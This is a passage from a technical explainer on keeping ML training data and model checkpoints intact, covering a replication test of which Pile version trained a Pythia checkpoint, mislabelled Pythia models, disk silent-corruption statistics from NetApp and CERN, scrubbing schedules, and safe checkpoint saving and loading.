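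Li tested this by repeating part of the training. Li trained one copy of the published step 0 weights on the standard Pile and another on the deduplicated Pile, using the software versions that an EleutherAI researcher had confirmed. Li then measured which copy came closer to the published checkpoint, using cosine similarity and the L2 distance ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, which is zero for identical weights.

An exact match was out of reach. EleutherAI had trained on 64 GPUs at once, while Li had at most 16, so each GPU had to process several small batches in turn and add up the results before updating the weights. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. These differences build up over many steps. The more batches each GPU had to add up, the further Li's models ended from the published one:

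| GPUs | Batches added up per GPU | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

The copy trained on the standard Pile was closer every time, as it was in two other setups with different GPUs and software versions. But the differences were small: in the first row, the cosine similarities were 0.999994 and 0.999992. Changing the number of batches changed the distance much more than switching the dataset did, so only figures within the same row are comparable. All the runs started from the same weights, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Li doesn't give the training step at which these distances were measured.

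As a control, Li ran the same test on the 70M deduplicated model, whose training data nobody had reason to doubt. There the deduplicated Pile came closer, as it should:

| Step | Distance, deduplicated Pile | Distance, standard Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 |

The control shows that the method can give the opposite answer, but it used a model 40 times smaller. Li also trained the 70M model on the deduplicated Pile with the documents in a different order. The distance at step 128 was 5.14, slightly larger than for the wrong dataset. The test therefore depends on the exact sequence of batches, so a large distance could mean the wrong data or the right data in the wrong order.

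Li also compared the suspect model with the separately trained models of generation 2, and its final checkpoint had a similarity of 0.456 to the standard model and 0.418 to the deduplicated one. Li called this comparison extremely noisy, and the overall result "convincing but not conclusive evidence" that EleutherAI had used the standard Pile. That assessment seems fair. If Li is right, the sharded files in generation 5's standard repository do contain a model trained on the standard Pile, because the two mistakes cancel out.

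In the same article, Li reported that EleutherAI was repairing the corrupt files.

### Two small models and a seed study

EleutherAI later added models with 14 and 31 million parameters to the Pythia suite. According to Pythia Paths, a guide to the suite's files, the repositories `pythia-14m` and `pythia-31m` held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026. EleutherAI then moved those models to new repositories whose names end in "deduped" and put models trained on the standard Pile under the old names.

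The mix-up affected PolyPythias, a 2025 study by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues of how much chance influences training. A number called a seed determines a model's random initial weights and the random order of its training data. The researchers trained nine more versions of five Pythia sizes with new seeds and compared them with the originals. Pythia Paths traced the original 14M and 31M models in the published evaluations to the deduplicated histories, while the nine new versions of each had used the standard Pile. At these two sizes, any difference between the original and the other nine could come from the data as well as the seed. Only two of the fifty models were affected, so findings that hold across all the sizes are probably still valid.

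EleutherAI's pages support most of this account. A copy of the project's documentation that ecosyste.ms saved in March 2025 lists both small models as standard and describes the ten versions as "otherwise identical". The current model list in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* gives `pythia-14m-deduped` and `pythia-31m-deduped` as the originals for the two small sizes, but standard models for the three larger sizes. The *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card confirms that this model was trained on the deduplicated Pile.

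The pages still contradict one another. The same card states that the 14M model has no version trained on the standard Pile, although Pythia Paths reports one under the old name. Another card, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, still lists plain `pythia-14m` as the original model in the seed study. Model cards are metadata that people write by hand, and nothing ensures that they match the files.

### The same fault in training data

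In a training corpus, the equivalent fault attaches an intact label or caption to the wrong item. It happens easily when a program stores images in one list and captions in another and matches them by position:

| Position | Image | Caption | After image 2 drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | "A dog" | Dog, "A dog" |
| 2 | Bridge | "A bridge" | Apple, "A bridge" |
| 3 | Apple | "An apple" | Train, "An apple" |
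| 4 | Train | "A train" | No image, "A train" |

When a failed download removes one image but not its caption, every later image is paired with the wrong caption. Separate hashes of the images and captions would still all match.

How noticeable such a shift is depends on the order of the data. If 50,000 images from ten equally common classes are in random order, moving the labels by one place makes about 90% of them wrong, and the model will plainly fail to learn. If the images are sorted by class, the same shift gives a wrong label only where one class ends and the next begins. That makes nine wrong labels, or ten if the last image ends up without one, and nobody is likely to notice. (Annotators also make mistakes, but those labels are wrong from the start, not misplaced.)

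In 2006, researchers at Duke University published models that used gene activity to predict which drugs would work against a tumour. Two biostatisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce the work and reported in 2009 that published gene lists were off by one row and that some data had the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels swapped. Duke had already begun clinical trials based on the models and later stopped them. Federal investigators eventually found that one of the Duke researchers had also used false data, so mislabelling wasn't the only problem.

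The remedy is to give each item an identifier and store that identifier with both the image and the caption, so that the program matches images to captions by identifier instead of by position. The record's hash should cover the identifier, the image and the caption.

Text corpora have a similar weak point in the tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbers. If number 1,000 stands for "river" in one tokenizer and "seven" in another, a corpus made with the first is nonsense to a model trained with the second, even though every number is valid. According to the Pythia documentation saved by ecosyste.ms, people sometimes end up with the wrong tokenizer, for reasons EleutherAI had been unable to find. EleutherAI advises them to compare two of the tokenizer's settings files with the published ones. If each shard's manifest included a hash of the tokenizer's files, a program could make this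 comparison.

Data order can go wrong in the same way. EleutherAI published separate index files for each seed of the PolyPythias models, and these files set the order in which the training program reads the Pile. Using the seed 3 files in a run meant for seed 4 would produce a different model than intended, even though every file was intact.

EleutherAI also published a SHA-256 hash for the complete deduplicated training file. Anyone can use it to check they have the right file, but it can't show which file the 2.8B training run opened. To show that, the training program would have had to hash its own input and save the result with each checkpoint.

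### Checks for a set of checkpoints

Xun's check, which requires all hashes to differ, takes the least effort. It may not require downloading the weights, which come to about 875 GB for the 154 checkpoints of the 2.8B model at 5.7 GB each, because the hosting site already lists their hashes. Comparing those takes seconds. The comparison should also cover related models, with a list of legitimate matches. For example, generations 1 and 2 of the 2.8B model are the same on purpose, and two models that start from the same seed can share their step 0 weights.

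Hashes miss copies that differ slightly or are in another file format. Cosine similarity finds them, but only late in training, because different models can also be very similar early on. The sound standard and deduplicated models of generation 2 had a similarity of 0.993 at step 1,000, which fell to 0.476 by step 16,000. For early checkpoints, a test of the model's behaviour works better. A model with random weights gives roughly equal probability to each of about 50,000 possible tokens, so its loss (a measure of prediction error) should be near ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. A much lower loss at step 0 means the file holds a trained model.

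The next measure is to store identifiers inside the files, which applies NetApp's method to weights and is an inference from storage practice. When the training program saves a checkpoint, it would write the model's name, the run, the step, and the hashes of the data manifest and the tokenizer into the file. The loading program would compare these with what the user requested and stop if they differed. The training program has to write these identifiers, because a conversion script that takes the step from a folder's name would copy any mistake in that name into the file.

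A checkpoint's step label may not match the actual training step. EleutherAI originally trained three of the Pythia sizes with batches twice as large as the others. It doubled the step numbers for those three so that checkpoints with the same label would have seen the same amount of text. Their `step1000` checkpoints therefore come from step 500. Labelling checkpoints by the number of tokens would avoid the confusion.

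Pinning a model to an exact version protects against names whose contents change. On Hugging Face, a name such as `pythia-14m` or `main` refers to whatever its owner last put there. A program that loaded `pythia-14m` by name in January 2026 and again in March could have received two different models without any error. Each version also has a commit identifier, a long code that always refers to the same files. Pythia Paths could uncover the problem in the seed study because the old 14M and 31M evaluations had recorded these codes. The published evaluations of the 70M deduplicated model recorded only branch names, so nobody can check them the same way from the records alone.

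With pinning, users also don't have to rely on claims that two names are equivalent. EleutherAI states in its model cards that `main` corresponds exactly to `step143000`. For the 70M deduplicated model, Pythia Paths found that the weight files under the two names had the same hash in one file format but different hashes in another. A harmless later conversion could explain the difference, but confirming that would require comparing the weights.

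A pinned version or a convincingly labeled file can still be the wrong model. The strongest of these checks is to replay one training step. The user loads a checkpoint, feeds it the next batch of data, performs the update and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This tests the weights, step number, data and training code together. It requires the weights, the optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. According to Pythia Paths, only a successful replay in the same software and hardware setup proves that training can continue exactly, even when all these files are available.

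One training step of the 2.8B-parameter Pythia model takes only a few minutes on one modern GPU. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a step of 2.1 million tokens takes around 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes this check harder to use. Developers who want to use it should save some pairs of consecutive checkpoints throughout training.

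Li's control also shows that replaying the first few steps is a poor test of the data. At step 2, the distance to the published 70M model was 0.00 with either dataset. Replaying a later step gives the data more chance to affect the result.

### Testing which data produced a model

Consecutive checkpoints are often unavailable, and retraining a large model to see which dataset fits is too expensive. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a test that takes less computation. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training.

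The tester measures the probability the model assigns to many passages from the training data, then checks whether it tends to be higher for passages that came later in the training order. If the developers shuffled the data at random, a model unconnected with that training run should show no correlation beyond chance, so the tester can calculate exactly how unlikely the observed correlation would be for such a model. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied this test to more than 40 models that other people had adapted from Pythia and OLMo, another open suite. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

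Pythia Paths notes that the original Pythia study found no strong link between a passage's position in training and whether the model could repeat it word for word. The two results are compatible because exact repetition is a crude measure, while the newer test adds up tiny differences in probability over many passages.

Judging from how it works, the same method could help settle the question about the 2.8B model. A tester would run it with the training orders of the standard Pile and the deduplicated Pile in turn, and see which order the model's probabilities follow. The method could not detect a swap between two model sizes trained on the same version of the Pile, because EleutherAI used the same order for all of them. It also requires a reliable record of the training order, which few developers publish.

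An earlier proposal would have developers collect the evidence during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces an outside verifier that a certain dataset produced a certain model. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards, and gives the verifier the data and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can repeat selected stretches of the training. A quicker test is possible because a model briefly fits its most recent data unusually well, so a checkpoint should predict the batches that came just before it better than comparable text. Choi and colleagues designed these tests to catch developers who lie about their data, but the tests would also expose an honest mistake, such as a training run that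 opened the wrong file.

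## How often stored data goes bad, and how often to re-read it

A checksum or an identity check works only when a program reads the data, so damage to a checkpoint that nobody opens can go unnoticed for years, and the backup may go bad in the meantime. Scrubbing finds damage sooner, but it requires repeatedly reading all the data. How often scrubbing is worthwhile depends on how often stored data goes bad and how likely two copies are to go bad together.

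### What NetApp counted

The most detailed public counts come from NetApp, whose storage systems sent logs of disk errors back to the company. *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2007) used these logs to track 1.53 million disks over 32 months, and found that about 3.45% developed at least one unreadable sector. The 2008 corruption study counted silent errors, mainly checksum mismatches, on 1.53 million disks over 41 months from January 2004.

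The disks fell into two classes. Nearline disks are cheaper SATA drives for bulk storage, and enterprise disks are more expensive Fibre Channel drives.

| | Nearline | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disks in the corruption study | 358,000 | 1.17 million |
| Disks with a checksum mismatch over the whole study | 0.86% | 0.065% |
| Disks with a checksum mismatch, average per year | 0.466% | 0.042% |
| Disks with a latent sector error, average per year | 9.5% | 1.4% |
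| Share of checksum mismatches that scrubs found | 49% | 73% |

Bairavasundaram and colleagues counted about 400,000 mismatches on 3,855 disks. The median affected disk had 3, but the mean was 104 because a few disks had thousands, with 33,000 on the worst one.

About 8% of the mismatches were found during RAID reconstruction, when the system rebuilds a failed disk from the others. With a single parity disk, the rebuild requires every remaining block to be good, so a corrupt block at that point means lost data.

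These figures may be incomplete because the logs don't record whether every disk was scrubbed regularly, and corruption in a block that nobody read was not counted. Rates also varied greatly between disk models. After 17 months, 3.5% of disks of one nearline model had a mismatch, compared with 0.27% of another. Larger disks did worse than smaller ones in seven of ten product families, but the researchers considered this too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Today's disks are far larger than those of 2004, so the old rates are only a rough guide.

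### CERN's test files

NetApp counted errors inside its own storage systems, while CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tested whole servers, including their memory, disk controllers and operating systems. *Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) describes a program that repeatedly wrote a 2 GB file with a known bit pattern, read it back and checked it against the pattern. The program ran on about 3,500 machines and reported about 1,000 errors in 41 PB of traffic, or about one per 41 TB. The errors occurred on only about 170 of the machines.

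There were several kinds of error. Single and double flipped bits usually came from bad memory, and sometimes occurred even in expensive error-correcting memory. Other files contained short chunks of random-looking data, which tended to appear when a machine was running out of memory and were often gone on a second read. In a third group, 64 KB regions held old data from an earlier test or from elsewhere on the disk, as would happen if a write were lost or went to the wrong place.

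StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007) summarises further results from Bernd Panzer-Steindel of CERN's IT group. The program found 500 errors on 100 machines in five weeks of testing. About 80% of the errors were damaged 64 KB regions, which CERN traced to a disk firmware bug that appeared with one make of controller. CERN had to update the firmware on 3,000 drives.

CERN also checked 33,700 stored files, totaling 8.7 TB, and found that 22 were corrupt, or about 1 in 1,500. The files averaged 258 MB, which is also a common size for dataset shards. At the same rate, a 100 TB corpus would contain about 250 corrupt files.

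The problem looks much smaller in NetApp's figures. If the same corpus filled ten nearline disks, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of them would develop a checksum mismatch within a year. The two estimates differ so much partly because CERN's includes corruption that happened on the way to the disk, and moving a byte from the network to a disk took six memory operations. NetApp's mismatches arose only after its system had computed a checksum, and the system could usually repair them. A corpus without end-to-end checks is closer to CERN's situation.

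### Solid-state drives and cloud storage

Newer public data mostly covers errors that drives report and drives that fail outright, so it is of little use for estimating silent corruption. Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant (2016) found that more than 20% of the flash drives they studied in Google's data centres developed an uncorrectable error within four years, although Google had to replace them less often than hard disks. These errors are the flash equivalent of latent sector errors, in which the drive detects that it can't return the data. Latent sector errors affected 3.45% of NetApp's hard disks in 32 months, but the two fleets differ too much for a close comparison.

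Arifuzzaman, Bhuiyan and colleagues note that such errors are rare on any one drive, but that the average time between them in the largest storage systems has fallen from months to hours. They also found these errors harder to predict than whole-disk failures.

The evidence on SSD faults that the drive doesn't report comes largely from laboratory tests. *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (Zheng, Zhang and Dajani, 2025) describes experiments that cut the power to dozens of SSDs at random moments during writes. Afterwards, some drives had corrupted bits, damaged metadata, partly written blocks or writes in the wrong order. The number of errors depended on the drive model and sometimes on the version of the operating system. The tests don't measure how often these errors occur in a data centre with backup power.

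Cloud providers mainly publish design targets. Amazon designs its S3 storage service for 99.999999999% durability a year, which would mean that a customer storing ten million objects loses one every 10,000 years on average. This target doesn't cover files damaged before upload, files the customer deleted by mistake, or faulty processors on the customer's side. Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) describes how engineers spent more than a year on decryption failures in a cloud storage engine before tracing them to one processor instruction.

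### Errors come in clusters

NetApp's 400,000 mismatches average 0.26 per disk, but only 0.25% of the disks had any. If the mismatches had been spread at random, about 23% of the disks would have had at least one. The worst 1% of the affected disks, about 39 of them, had more than half of all the mismatches.

Mismatches also cluster within a disk. On nearline disks with between 2 and 10 bad blocks, more than half of the bad blocks were right next to another. Among all disks with at least two mismatches, runs of bad blocks averaged 3.4 blocks, or about 14 KB, and 0.7% of these disks had a run of at least 1,000 blocks. That is about 4 MB, enough to hold a million tokens at four bytes each. Damage to a corpus is therefore more likely to be a continuous stretch of bad data in one or two shards than isolated wrong characters scattered across all of them.

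Latent sector errors also cluster in time. In *Understanding Latent Sector Errors and How to Protect Against Them*, Schroeder, Damouras and Gill (2010) analysed NetApp data on 47,128 disks with at least one such error, following each disk for a year after its first. On 55 to 85% of the disks, depending on the disk model, all the errors appeared within a single two-week period. This points to a single event, such as a scratch, rather than slow wear. Many earlier calculations of disk reliability had assumed that errors arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), but this assumption fitted the NetApp data poorly.

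A first checksum mismatch is a strong warning of more. A nearline disk had a 0.66% chance of developing a mismatch in its first 17 months, but one that did had about a 60% chance of developing more. Enterprise disks rarely developed a mismatch, but those that did tended to develop many, so Bairavasundaram and colleagues suggest replacing an enterprise disk as soon as it has one. They also advise storing redundant data far from the original on the disk and writing it at a different time, since one bad write could corrupt both.

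### Copies that fail together

Keeping the second copy on another disk gives only partial protection. In one NetApp system, 92 disks developed checksum mismatches. If disks failed independently, the chance of this would have been less than one in a trillion. Bairavasundaram and colleagues suspected a shared part, such as the controller of a disk shelf, and knew of cases where adapters between the disks and the rest of the system had corrupted data.

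Disks can also share a fault without sharing any equipment. Many drives of one nearline model had mismatches at the same block numbers, even though the drives were in different storage systems and NetApp's software stored nothing special in those blocks. A firmware bug is a likely explanation. Two copies stored at the same block number on two such drives could go bad together, so the researchers recommend using different block numbers for each copy.

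Age can have the same effect. *Two weeks chasing a ghost*, a 2026 post on a forum run by the backup company Veeam, describes a firmware bug in Micron SSDs that depends on how many hours a drive has been running. Drives that a company installs on the same day and never turns off will reach the critical number of hours together. The post warns owners of certain models from around 2018 and 2019 that they may have only weeks left.

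One drive model can fail far more often than the average. According to StorageReview's *Backblaze 2025 Year-End Drive Stats*, the storage company Backblaze had 341,664 drives at the end of 2025 and an annual failure rate of 1.36%. But StorageReview's *Backblaze Q3 2025 Drive Stats* lists a 16 TB Toshiba model with an annualised rate of 16.95% for the third quarter. These are failures of whole drives, and a rate for a single quarter can vary widely. Still, anyone who kept both copies of a corpus on that model would have taken a much larger risk than the fleet average suggests.

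At least one copy of training data and checkpoints should therefore be on a different model of drive, with different firmware and preferably of a different age. A copy with another provider also protects against a shared software bug.

### Choosing an interval

If a scrubber reads everything once in each interval *T*, an error that occurs at a random moment goes undetected for *T*/2 on average. NetApp scrubbed its disks about every two weeks, so errors went undetected for about a week on average.

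The wait matters because a second copy can go bad during it. Let λ be the rate at which one copy of a file goes bad, and suppose there are two copies. One or the other goes bad at a rate of 2λ, and the remaining copy then has a chance of about λ*T*/2 of going bad before the next scrub. The file is therefore lost at a rate of about

2λ × λ*T*/2 = λ²*T*

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 shards and λ is 0.001 per year, a rate invented for this example. With one scrub a year, each shard has about a one in a million chance of being lost per year, so the owner loses a shard about once in ten years. With monthly scrubs, the owner loses a shard about once in 120 years.

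That calculation treats the copies as independent. If 1% of errors instead have a shared cause that damages both copies at once, these errors alone destroy 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 shards a year, or one shard a year in a set of 100,000. More frequent scrubbing doesn't prevent this, because both copies are already bad before the scrub runs. Once scrubs are reasonably frequent, money is better spent on making the copies less alike than on shortening the interval further.

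### The order of reading

A scrubber can also find errors sooner by reading a disk in a different order. Schroeder and colleagues compared five policies by replaying the errors in NetApp's logs:

| Policy | What the scrubber does | Average time to find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reads the disk from start to end at a slow, constant rate | Baseline |
| Local | Reads the next 128 MB faster after finding an error | Almost unchanged |
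| Accelerated | Reads the rest of the disk faster after finding an error | Little improvement |
| Staggered | Divides the disk into 128 MB regions, reads the first 1 MB of each, then the second 1 MB of each, and so on | 10 to 20% shorter |
| Accelerated staggered | Uses the staggered order, but reads a whole region faster after finding an error in it | 10 to 20% shorter |

The improvements in the table are for scrub intervals of 7 to 14 days. They grow with longer intervals, and the largest was about 40%.

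Local and accelerated scrubbing help only after the first error is found, when a standard scrubber would soon reach most of the other errors anyway because they are close by. Staggered scrubbing finds the first error sooner. Suppose a scratch damages ten scattered 1 MB segments within one region. A standard scrub every 14 days takes 7 days on average to reach that region. A staggered scrub visits the region 128 times in those 14 days and reaches one of the ten bad segments after about 14/11 days, or 31 hours. The measured gain is much smaller, probably because most errors sit in a single segment, where the order of reading makes no difference.

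The logs recorded when the system detected an error, not when the error occurred, so the researchers repeated the comparison with three assumptions about the true times. When they assumed that errors found together had occurred together, which fits the clustering, the gains stayed the same or grew. When they assumed that every error had occurred at an independent random time, the gain from staggering fell to 2–5%.

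Staggering doesn't require more frequent scrubs, and segments of 1 MB or more are large enough to keep reading fast. The owner of a corpus could do something similar by checking one shard from each disk in turn instead of finishing one disk before starting the next. This is an inference from disks to shards, and nobody has measured the benefit for a corpus.

### Checking a random sample

Some collections are too large to re-read often. CERN's ALICE experiment has about 200 PB of data at sites around the world, and reading it all at 10 GB/s would take 231 days. *Analysis of data integrity and storage quality of a distributed storage system* (2021) describes a program that regularly checks random samples instead. According to *Disk management tools* (2024), the size of the sample from each site is proportional to the site's capacity. Jobs on nearby computers download the chosen files, compute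 their MD5 checksums and compare them with the recorded values. The jobs also count the files they can't open.

The mathematics of such an audit is simple. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is damaged and the auditor checks *c* blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one bad block is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*

If 1% of blocks are damaged, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰) of including at least one damaged block. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese and colleagues, 2007) used this example when it proposed a way to check that a storage provider still has a file without downloading it. The provider combines the blocks that the customer picks into a short proof. The number of blocks needed doesn't depend on the size of the collection, so 460 are enough for a terabyte or a petabyte.

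The auditor has to choose the blocks independently. Damage occurs in clusters, so reading 460 blocks in a row from one shard is closer to making a single draw.

Sampling is good at finding widespread damage, such as a failed site or a faulty batch of drives, but poor at finding small amounts. At CERN's rate of 1 bad file in 1,500, a sample of 460 files has only about a 26% chance of including a bad one. A 99% chance would require reading about 7,000 files, or 1.8 TB. If one shard in a set of 100,000 is bad, 460 checks have a 0.46% chance of finding it, and a 99% chance requires reading 99,000 shards, so the auditor may as well read them all. For the same reason, an attacker who changes only a few documents can escape most audits that rely on sampling.

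Even when a sample finds damage, it doesn't show which other files are affected. Prigoreanu (2024), in *ALICE File Consistency Check System*, describes this incomplete picture of a storage site as the main problem with ALICE's samples. CERN therefore also developed a full consistency check. The two methods work well together because a sample gives early warning of a large failure, while a slower full scrub finds the isolated errors.

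### A 100 TB corpus and a shelf of old checkpoints

Most training corpora are small enough to read in full. At 10 GB/s, a pass over 100 TB takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Reading at that speed requires fast SSDs or about fifty hard disks in parallel, and computing SHA-256 hashes at that speed requires about ten processor cores at 1 GB/s each. A weekly pass would use the storage system's full read speed less than 2% of the time. If that would disturb other work, the scrubber can read at a steady 165 MB/s and still finish in a week.

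There is little reason to rely on samples for a corpus of this size. A sensible routine is a full pass every week or month, plus one shortly before each large training run, since 2.8 hours is short compared with weeks of training. An extra pass is also worthwhile after the owner moves the data, updates drive firmware or finds a first error.

Archived checkpoints need scrubs more than the corpus does, because nobody opens them in normal work. They can also take up more space than the corpus. In a common training setup, a checkpoint with the optimizer state needs about 14 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint takes 14 TB. A hundred of them take 1.4 PB, and reading them all at 10 GB/s takes 39 hours. A scrub every three months would use less than 2% of that reading capacity and would find an error about six weeks after it occurs, on average. Without a second copy, a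 scrub can only detect the loss, but it may do so while the developers can still recreate the checkpoint.

Checkpoints on tape or in a cloud provider's cheapest storage tier are harder to check because someone has to retrieve them first, often for a fee, but Kelemen recommended regular re-reading for tapes too. A reasonable compromise is to keep the few most important checkpoints, such as the final one and those from the start of each training phase, on storage that a program can scrub easily, and to retrieve a random sample of the others once or twice a year.

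### Whether training counts as a scrub

A training run reads large parts of the corpus, which can reduce the need for a separate scrub, but these reads detect silent corruption only if the loading program compares the data with a hash. Many loading programs read small pieces from different places in a shard, so they can't check a hash of the whole shard and need hashes for individual records or blocks.

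Training can also leave some of the stored data unread. A developer may train on some sources several times and leave others out. A 90-day run that goes through the corpus once reads each shard on only one of those days. Later reads may come from a copy in memory or on a local SSD, which doesn't check the original. Normal reads also skip the redundant data. If there are three copies of a shard, the program usually reads just one, and the other two could be bad without anyone knowing.

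A training run detects an error only when it needs the data. It must then wait for a good copy, skip the shard or stop, while thousands of processors may sit idle. A scrub would have detected the error earlier and at less expense.

Verified reads during training are still worth having because they cover the network and the training machines' memory, which a scrub inside the storage system doesn't reach. They supplement scrubbing, and the storage operator can shorten the next scrub by skipping copies that a program has recently read from disk and verified in full.

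### What scrubbing costs

Checking takes capacity from other work. Panzer-Steindel estimated that the extra protection CERN wanted would double the disk performance its servers needed, and might require 50% more processor capacity. Operators may respond by slowing the scrubber until it checks too little data to be useful. *Integrity Checking and Monitoring of Files on the CASTOR Disk Servers* (Lien, 2011) describes an earlier CERN scan that gave normal traffic such high priority that it checked extremely few files a day. At 10 MB/s, one pass over a 100 TB corpus would take almost four months. Operators should therefore track how long it has been since the scrubber last read each file, not just whether the scrubber is running.

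In the cloud, the fees depend on where the check runs. Downloading 100 TB from a large provider can cost several thousand dollars at list prices, but running the check in the same region as the data usually avoids the transfer charge.

A mismatch can also be a false alarm, since a fault in the scrubbing machine's memory or processor can produce a wrong hash for an intact file. Some of the errors in Kelemen's tests were transient. Another machine should re-read the file from the disk before anyone replaces it.

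Schroeder and colleagues found little sign that reading wears out drives. Most known causes of latent sector errors involve writing, or can occur whenever a disk is spinning. In data from five Google clusters, each with more than 50,000 drives, they also found no correlation between how much a drive read and how many latent sector errors it developed. They still did not assume that scrubbing causes no wear, and compared policies only at equal scrub frequencies.

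Reading an SSD block many times can slightly disturb the charge in neighbouring cells, and the drive rewrites the data before this becomes a problem. A weekly scrub adds only 52 reads of each block a year, far too few to disturb the charge this way.

For large hard disks, the manufacturer's workload rating may be the tighter limit. Many enterprise models are rated for 550 TB a year, counting both reads and writes. A weekly scrub of a full 20 TB disk reads 1,040 TB a year, almost twice that. A monthly scrub reads 240 TB a year, which leaves more than half of the rated workload for training.

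## Saving, loading and publishing model weights safely

Scrubbing protects a checkpoint once its files are complete and their hashes are recorded. A checkpoint can also go wrong while the training program is saving it or when another program loads it.

### From memory to disk

Large checkpoints take a long time to write, and developers save them often. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a full checkpoint of the Beam model was 7.7 TB in pretraining, and the developers saved one every 250 steps. In a later reinforcement learning run, a full checkpoint was 14.5 TB, and they saved one every two steps. To avoid long pauses, the training program copies its state from the GPUs to ordinary memory, and a separate service writes that copy to storage while training continues. The service can finish writing the copy even if the training job crashes.

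All the weights in the copy must come from the same training step. If the program updates the weights before the copy is complete, some tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model) will be from, say, step 5,000 and others from step 5,001. The program should therefore delay the update until it has copied everything, then hash each tensor in the copy before any storage software handles it. Tensor hashes locate damage more precisely than file hashes and, like record hashes in a corpus, remain valid when the tensors are regrouped into different files.

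The service can then write each shard as follows:

1. Write the shard under a temporary name, such as `shard-17.tmp`.
2. Tell the operating system to force the data out to the disk, since an ordinary write can stay in memory for many seconds.
3. Read the file back and compare its tensors with their hashes. It's better if another machine does this, because the first one may return the data from memory instead of the disk.
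4. Rename the file to `shard-17`.

Renaming a file within one file system is atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all. Other programs therefore never find half a shard under the final name, and a crash before the rename leaves only a temporary file, which is safe to delete.

Renaming protects one file, but a large checkpoint has many files, written by different workers. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), which describes a system for saving large models, warns that the failure of a single worker can corrupt the entire checkpoint. Training programs therefore use a barrier, a point where every worker waits until all the others have finished. With about 10,000 GPUs, the barrier stalled training for about 20 seconds each time, so ByteCheckpoint checks in the background that all workers have finished.

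Even with a barrier, a checkpoint on disk can contain files from different saves. Suppose a save at step 5,000 crashes after replacing 63 of the 64 shards from step 4,000. All 64 files are complete, and their tensors have the right shapes. Run and step identifiers reveal the mixture if every shard has its own. One process should write the manifest last, after confirming that every shard is present and has the same step, and the loading program should reject any checkpoint without a manifest. Each checkpoint should also have its own directory, so that an old manifest is never stored with new shards.

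The checkpoint then needs a copy on another machine. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a project to speed up the training of a Qwen model, saved 923 GB checkpoints to SSDs inside the training machines. Each save took about 70 seconds, but the checkpoint would be lost if a machine had to be replaced. Whoever makes the second copy should check it against the manifest after writing it, as in Saltzer and colleagues' file transfer. *FlashNext-RL* also reports that training resumed from a checkpoint reproduced the next step of the live run, which is a much stronger test than a hash.

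### What the file formats check

Many developers publish weights in safetensors, a format that Hugging Face created to replace the older pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program loads a file. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation, a file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers follow the header.

In 2023, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the library did not sufficiently compare the header with the size of the data. Version 0.7.0 does. The code in safetensors' *tensor.rs* requires the tensors to follow one another without gaps or overlaps and to end exactly where the file ends. It also compares each tensor's size with its shape and number type. It has no checksum, so many faults pass:

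| Fault | Does loading the file reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The file is too short or too long | Yes |
| Two tensors overlap | Yes |
| A bit flips in a weight | No |
| A weight is infinite or "not a number" (NaN) | No |
| The header labels bfloat16 weights as float16 | No |
| The shard comes from a different training step | No |

Bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits, so mislabeling one as the other leaves all the sizes correct. But the bits that represent 0.01 in bfloat16 represent about 1.035 in float16.

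Version 0.7.0 also writes directly to the final file name and doesn't force the data to disk. A crash usually leaves a short file, which the size check detects. After a power failure, however, some file systems can leave a file of the right length that is partly filled with zeros, and it would load normally. Developers can avoid this by writing to a temporary file, forcing it to disk and then renaming it themselves. They can also store the run, the step and the tensor hashes as free text in the header.

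The FlashNext-RL developers used the distributed checkpoint format of PyTorch, a widely used training library. Each process writes its own files, then one process writes a metadata file with the names, shapes and locations of the tensors. Because this file is written last, PyTorch can't load a checkpoint if the save to a new directory was interrupted. In versions released up to 2025, the metadata didn't include hashes of the tensors' values, so developers had to add their own.

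### Weights that load but are wrong

A correct file can still produce a wrong model if the loading program misreads it. Suppose a program saves this matrix row by row, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and another program reads the numbers column by column:

```
saved:  1 2 3        loaded:  1 3 5
        4 5 6                 2 4 6
```

The file's hash matches, and the matrix has the right shape, but four of its six numbers are in the wrong place.

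*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports a real case of mismatched layouts. The system it describes trains small language models on the Neural Engine, a chip in Apple devices. When the layout of a checkpoint's tensors didn't match the chip's weight format, the program wrote corrupted weight files that loaded without an error. Another bug made the chip use old weights, because the program had prepared the calculations before loading the checkpoint. Together with a third bug, these faults made training fail at the second step every time in the earlier system that Orion built on.

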